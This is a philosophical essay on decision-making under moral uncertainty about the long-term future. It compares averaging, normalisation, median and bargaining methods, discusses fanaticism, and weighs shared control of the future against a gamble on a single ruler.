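The calculations so far have mostly taken one view of value at a time, but few people are certain which view is right. An evaluator might give some credence to a fussy view on which a shared future is worth almost nothing, and some to an easygoing view on which it is nearly ideal. The evaluator could average the values, weighting each view by its credence, but the same credences can make a decent future look mostly great or nearly worthless, depending on how the views are put on a common scale.

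### Three views and two options

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill use three utilitarian views, each with a credence of one third. One is unbounded, and so linear in resources. The other two cap value at the same low level, but only one also limits how bad a future can be.

| Outcome | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
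| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The average value of common-sense utopia is

(0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.533.

Averaged this way, a guaranteed common-sense utopia is about as good as a gamble with a 53% chance of a best feasible future and a 47% chance of extinction. It barely counts as mostly great, even though it is almost worthless on one of the three views.

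Moorhouse and MacAskill then compare two options:

| | Eutopia | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

"Eutopia" is their word for a near-best future. For simplicity, let eutopia be worth as much as a best feasible future, and let dystopia be the worst feasible future. The safety-focused option is then worth 0.05 on the unbounded view and 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77 on each of the other views. The upside-focused option is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 on the first two views, but 0.7 − 1,000 = −999.3 on the view with a ceiling and no floor.

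The averages are 0.53 for safety and −333 for upside. The upside-focused option therefore looks far worse than extinction, almost entirely because of a 10% chance of an outcome that is terrible on one view.

### Putting the views on one scale

This average is problematic because a value scale has no natural unit. Multiplying every number in one column by 10,000 leaves that view's ranking of gambles unchanged but makes the view count for 10,000 times as much in the average. Setting extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 in every column assumes that the difference in value between them is the same on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this choice entirely arbitrary.

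One alternative is to look for things that pairs of views do seem to agree about. The two views without a floor both count suffering in proportion to its amount, and they agree about every choice that involves only bad things. It is natural to conclude that the worst future is equally bad on both, which means multiplying the unbounded column by 10,000. The two bounded views agree about every choice among futures better than extinction, so their columns can stay as they are. The result is:

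| Outcome | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Worst feasible future | −10,000 | −1 | −10,000 |

Common-sense utopia now has nearly the same value on each view, but the views differ on how much better a future could be. The safety-focused option averages (500.9 + 0.77 + 0.77) / 3 ≈ 167, and the upside-focused one averages (6,000 + 0.6 − 999.3) / 3 ≈ 1,667. Common-sense utopia is worth about 0.0003 of the best future's average value, down from 0.533, even though the credences haven't changed.

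A third method, variance normalisation, gives every view the same spread of values. It starts with a prior probability distribution over how the future might go, calculates the standard deviation of value on each view, and uses that as the view's unit of value. The aim is to prevent any view from treating things in general as higher-stakes than another does. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that the two options are close under this method, with safety slightly ahead.

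That result depends on the prior. If the four outcomes in the table are equally likely, the upside-focused option wins by 0.46 to 0.35. If the prior instead gives the best future 10%, common-sense utopia 40%, extinction 49.9% and the worst future 0.1%, the safety-focused option wins by 0.66 to 0.08. This is because a terrible future that is rare in the prior adds less to the standard deviation, so its badness counts for more.

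Another method holds fixed the gap between the worst future and extinction, and a further one holds fixed the gap between the worst and best futures. The table shows all five methods. Each row has its own units, so numbers can be compared only within a row.

| What the views agree on | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| Gap between the worst future and extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
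| Gap between the worst and best futures | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Spread of value over a prior | Slightly ahead | Slightly behind |
| Pairwise comparisons | 167 | 1,667 |

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first three methods because they depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within reach is over a billion times larger than they had thought. On an unbounded view, this makes the best future over a billion times better. If that future's value is fixed at 1, the value of anything of a known size, such as saving a particular city, shrinks to less than a billionth of what it was on that view. It would be odd if learning that the universe is larger made unbounded views almost irrelevant to ordinary choices.

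### How far the options resemble the two kinds of control

The safety-focused option roughly resembles pluralistic control, with its decent and fairly predictable future, and the upside-focused option roughly resembles a gamble on a ruler, though Moorhouse and MacAskill don't present the options this way.

The biggest difference is the 70% chance of eutopia. The evidence about who would gain control, and how they would reflect, doesn't support a figure that high. Under pairwise comparison, with the chance of dystopia still at 10%, the upside-focused option wins only if its chance of eutopia is above about 25%. At 5%, its average is about −500. So even under the method most favourable to the gamble, a ruler with poor odds of eutopia and a serious chance of creating a dystopia is the worse choice.

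The safety-focused option also understates what sharing power could achieve. It usually yields common-sense utopia, which has almost no value on the unbounded view, but people who share the universe could put much of it to the best uses. Suppose trade secures half of the universe for those uses, as it did in the model with equal numbers of bodhisattvas and rivals. The shared future is then worth 0.5 on the unbounded view and, if nobody creates anything terrible, at least 0.8 on the others. Its pairwise average is at least

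(5,000 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 ≈ 1,667,

which matches the upside-focused option without any gamble. With many more rivals, though, the shared future might be worth only 0.001 on the unbounded view, and its pairwise average would fall to about 4.

On the other hand, the safety-focused option has no chance of dystopia, whereas in a world of many powers, some might carry out their threats. Under pairwise comparison, each percentage point added to the chance of dystopia lowers the average by about 67.

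The example also treats eutopia as one outcome that all three views rate equally highly. But a real ruler would have particular values. A ruler who built a common-sense utopia and left the other galaxies empty would have created a mostly-great future according to the two bounded views, but wasted nearly everything according to the unbounded one. The chance that a ruler succeeds therefore depends on the view, so a single figure like 70% can't represent it.

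### Whether unbounded views should dominate

Moorhouse and MacAskill are wary of strong conclusions, but they do conclude that the fairest ways of handling uncertainty about how fragile value is are themselves fussy. On the two methods they find most plausible, variance and pairwise comparison, the gap between extinction and the best future is larger on the unbounded view than on either bounded one. The unbounded view should therefore have the most influence when every option is better than extinction.

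The unbounded view's influence is easy to underestimate. Compared with a guaranteed common-sense utopia, a gamble with a 1% chance of the best future and a 99% chance of extinction gains 99 pairwise units on the unbounded view and loses 0.79 on the bounded ones. Anyone whose credence in the unbounded view is above about 0.8% should therefore take the gamble. A value of 0.0001 for common-sense utopia is generous on that view, since such a utopia fills only one of some 10²² star systems. With a more realistic value, a credence of about one in 10²⁰ would be enough.

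For variance normalisation, the claim again depends on the prior. If the prior gives common-sense utopia 95%, the best future 3% and extinction 2%, the gap between extinction and the best future is about 8.5 standard deviations on the bounded view and 5.9 on the unbounded one, because outcomes vary less on the bounded view. The claim holds for priors that spread probability more widely, but someone who expects survival to lead almost automatically to common-sense utopia could reject it.

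Moorhouse and MacAskill mention another way to resist the claim, which is to imagine advocates of the different views dividing up influence before anyone knows what the universe is like. Advocates of unbounded views would want most of their influence in universes where people could create far more value than they can in ours, perhaps even infinite value. In return, they would accept very little influence in our universe. But it's unclear why an evaluator who already knows roughly what our universe is like should be bound by this bargain.

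### Fanaticism

A method is fanatical if a theory with very low credence determines what it recommends because the stakes are enormous under that theory. The threshold of one in 10²⁰ is an example, and the cautious result in the first comparison has the same flaw. With the gap between extinction and the best future fixed, a credence of 0.02% in the view with no floor is enough to reject the upside-focused option, if the remaining credence is split evenly between the other two views. So fanaticism can favour gambling on a controller, but it can also rule out anything with a small chance of a terrible outcome.

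Philosophers usually discuss the problem in terms of choiceworthiness, the strength of the moral reasons for an option according to a theory. Maximising expected choiceworthiness means choosing the option with the highest average, weighted by credence. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) proves that this rule is fanatical in the most extreme sense it defines. In the paper's example, a firefighting robot has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in a strict duty to rescue anyone in immediate danger. It can save either one person it can see or an expected two people behind a closed door. The options score −2 and −1 under utilitarianism, and −1,000 and −10,000 under the strict duty. The weighted averages are about −12 and −101, so the robot saves the person it can see, even though it is almost sure of utilitarianism, which favours the other option.

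In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) reply that ordinary decision theory already has this problem with tiny probabilities of huge payoffs, and that whatever solves it there will probably solve it here. In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) doubts this. One could put a ceiling on the numbers before averaging them, but that hides real differences. In one of Baker's cases, a theory with 49% credence puts 100,000 units at stake and a theory with 51% credence puts 10,000 at stake on the other side. It seems clear that the first should win, but if the ceiling makes the two numbers nearly equal, the second does. An evaluator might also be unsure whether to have a ceiling at all. The stakes are far higher if there shouldn't be one, so the same problem arises in deciding whether to use one.

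The evaluator also cannot simply rule out the extreme theories. For any moral theory, there is another with the same verdicts and explanations, but on which everything matters a million times more. Baker argues that nobody can know that all such theories are false, since they fit our moral judgements exactly as well as the original.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* raises a similar problem about fragile value itself. Suppose someone gives some credence to the view that the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than typical ones, and a tenth as much to the view that they are a hundred thousand times better. If the series continues, with each view making the best uses a hundred times better again and being a tenth as credible, each adds ten times as much to the expected value of the best use as the one before, so the total has no limit. An evaluator who averages over these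 views is guided by the most extreme theory of fragility rather than the one with the best evidence.

Forethought thinks that equalising variance could itself lead to fanaticism. Baker is readier to accept that it avoids fanaticism, but argues that it does so only by ignoring how much is at stake. He imagines someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding ethics of famine relief and in Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion that tells people to take it easy. Most of us would say that this person should give much more to famine relief than to bowling, because much more is at stake if Singer is right. Equalising variance removes that reason by giving both theories equal influence over the decision.

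### Approaches that don't average

Some philosophers avoid fanaticism by not averaging at all. Under one such approach, My Favourite Theory, people follow whichever theory they find most credible. Here the three views are tied, so it gives no clear answer. If the two bounded views count as one theory, they have two thirds of the credence and favour safety, but the choice then depends awkwardly on how one counts theories. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, reject this approach in favour of averaging wherever possible.

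Szabo and colleagues propose choosing the option with the highest median value, weighting each theory by its credence, and prove that this rule is not fanatical. The median is 0.77 for the safety-focused option and 0.6 for the upside-focused one, whether one fixes the gap between extinction and the best future or uses pairwise comparisons. The two bounded views both put the safety-focused option at 0.77, so the unbounded view can't change its median. For the upside-focused option, the unbounded view's figure rises from 0.6 to 6,000, but the middle of the three values is still 0.6. The drawback is that if theories with 51% of the credence agree, the other theories may have no influence, however high the stakes are under them.

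In a moral parliament, imaginary delegates debate and bargain over what to do, and each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the evaluator's credence in it. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, develop a related method modelled on a market. Each theory's representative receives a share of the evaluator's resources equal to the evaluator's credence in that theory, and can spend it or trade with the others.

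Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of Jane, who is torn between a view on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anyone is wrong. If she splits her money between a fertility charity and a contraception charity, the effects cancel out and each view's representative gets 0. Preventing malaria is worth 3 on both views, so the representatives agree to spend everything on that. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. Multiplying one view's values by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the choice stays the same. The method therefore needs no common scale, and a view doesn't get more influence by having higher stakes.

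When an option can't be divided, each representative gets a lottery ticket instead, and may make deals before the draw. If only the safety-focused and upside-focused options are available, no deal helps everyone, and safety has a two-thirds chance of being drawn. The evaluator runs the lottery in one version of the method, and in another chooses the more likely option, safety.

A third option could do better than the lottery. In the original units, the lottery is worth about 0.23 on the unbounded view, 0.71 on the view with a ceiling and a floor, and −333 on the view with only a ceiling. All three representatives would therefore prefer a shared future worth 0.3 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on the others. Such a future might combine a common-sense utopia nearby, trade over the distant galaxies and a firm ban on creating suffering. A single evaluator using this method can therefore end up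 favouring something close to pluralistic control, for much the same reason that different people might agree to it.

This approach ignores differences in stakes between theories, so Baker's complaint about Dudeism applies to it too. Its outcome can also depend on how the evaluator groups decisions. The representatives may have nothing to trade if they only consider who rules, but if they also consider a law against torture, a representative who cares most about the law can give way on who rules. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest grouping whatever a person can decide at one time. That seems reasonable for an individual like Jane, but it's harder to apply to a society that moves towards or away from concentrated power through many separate choices over decades.
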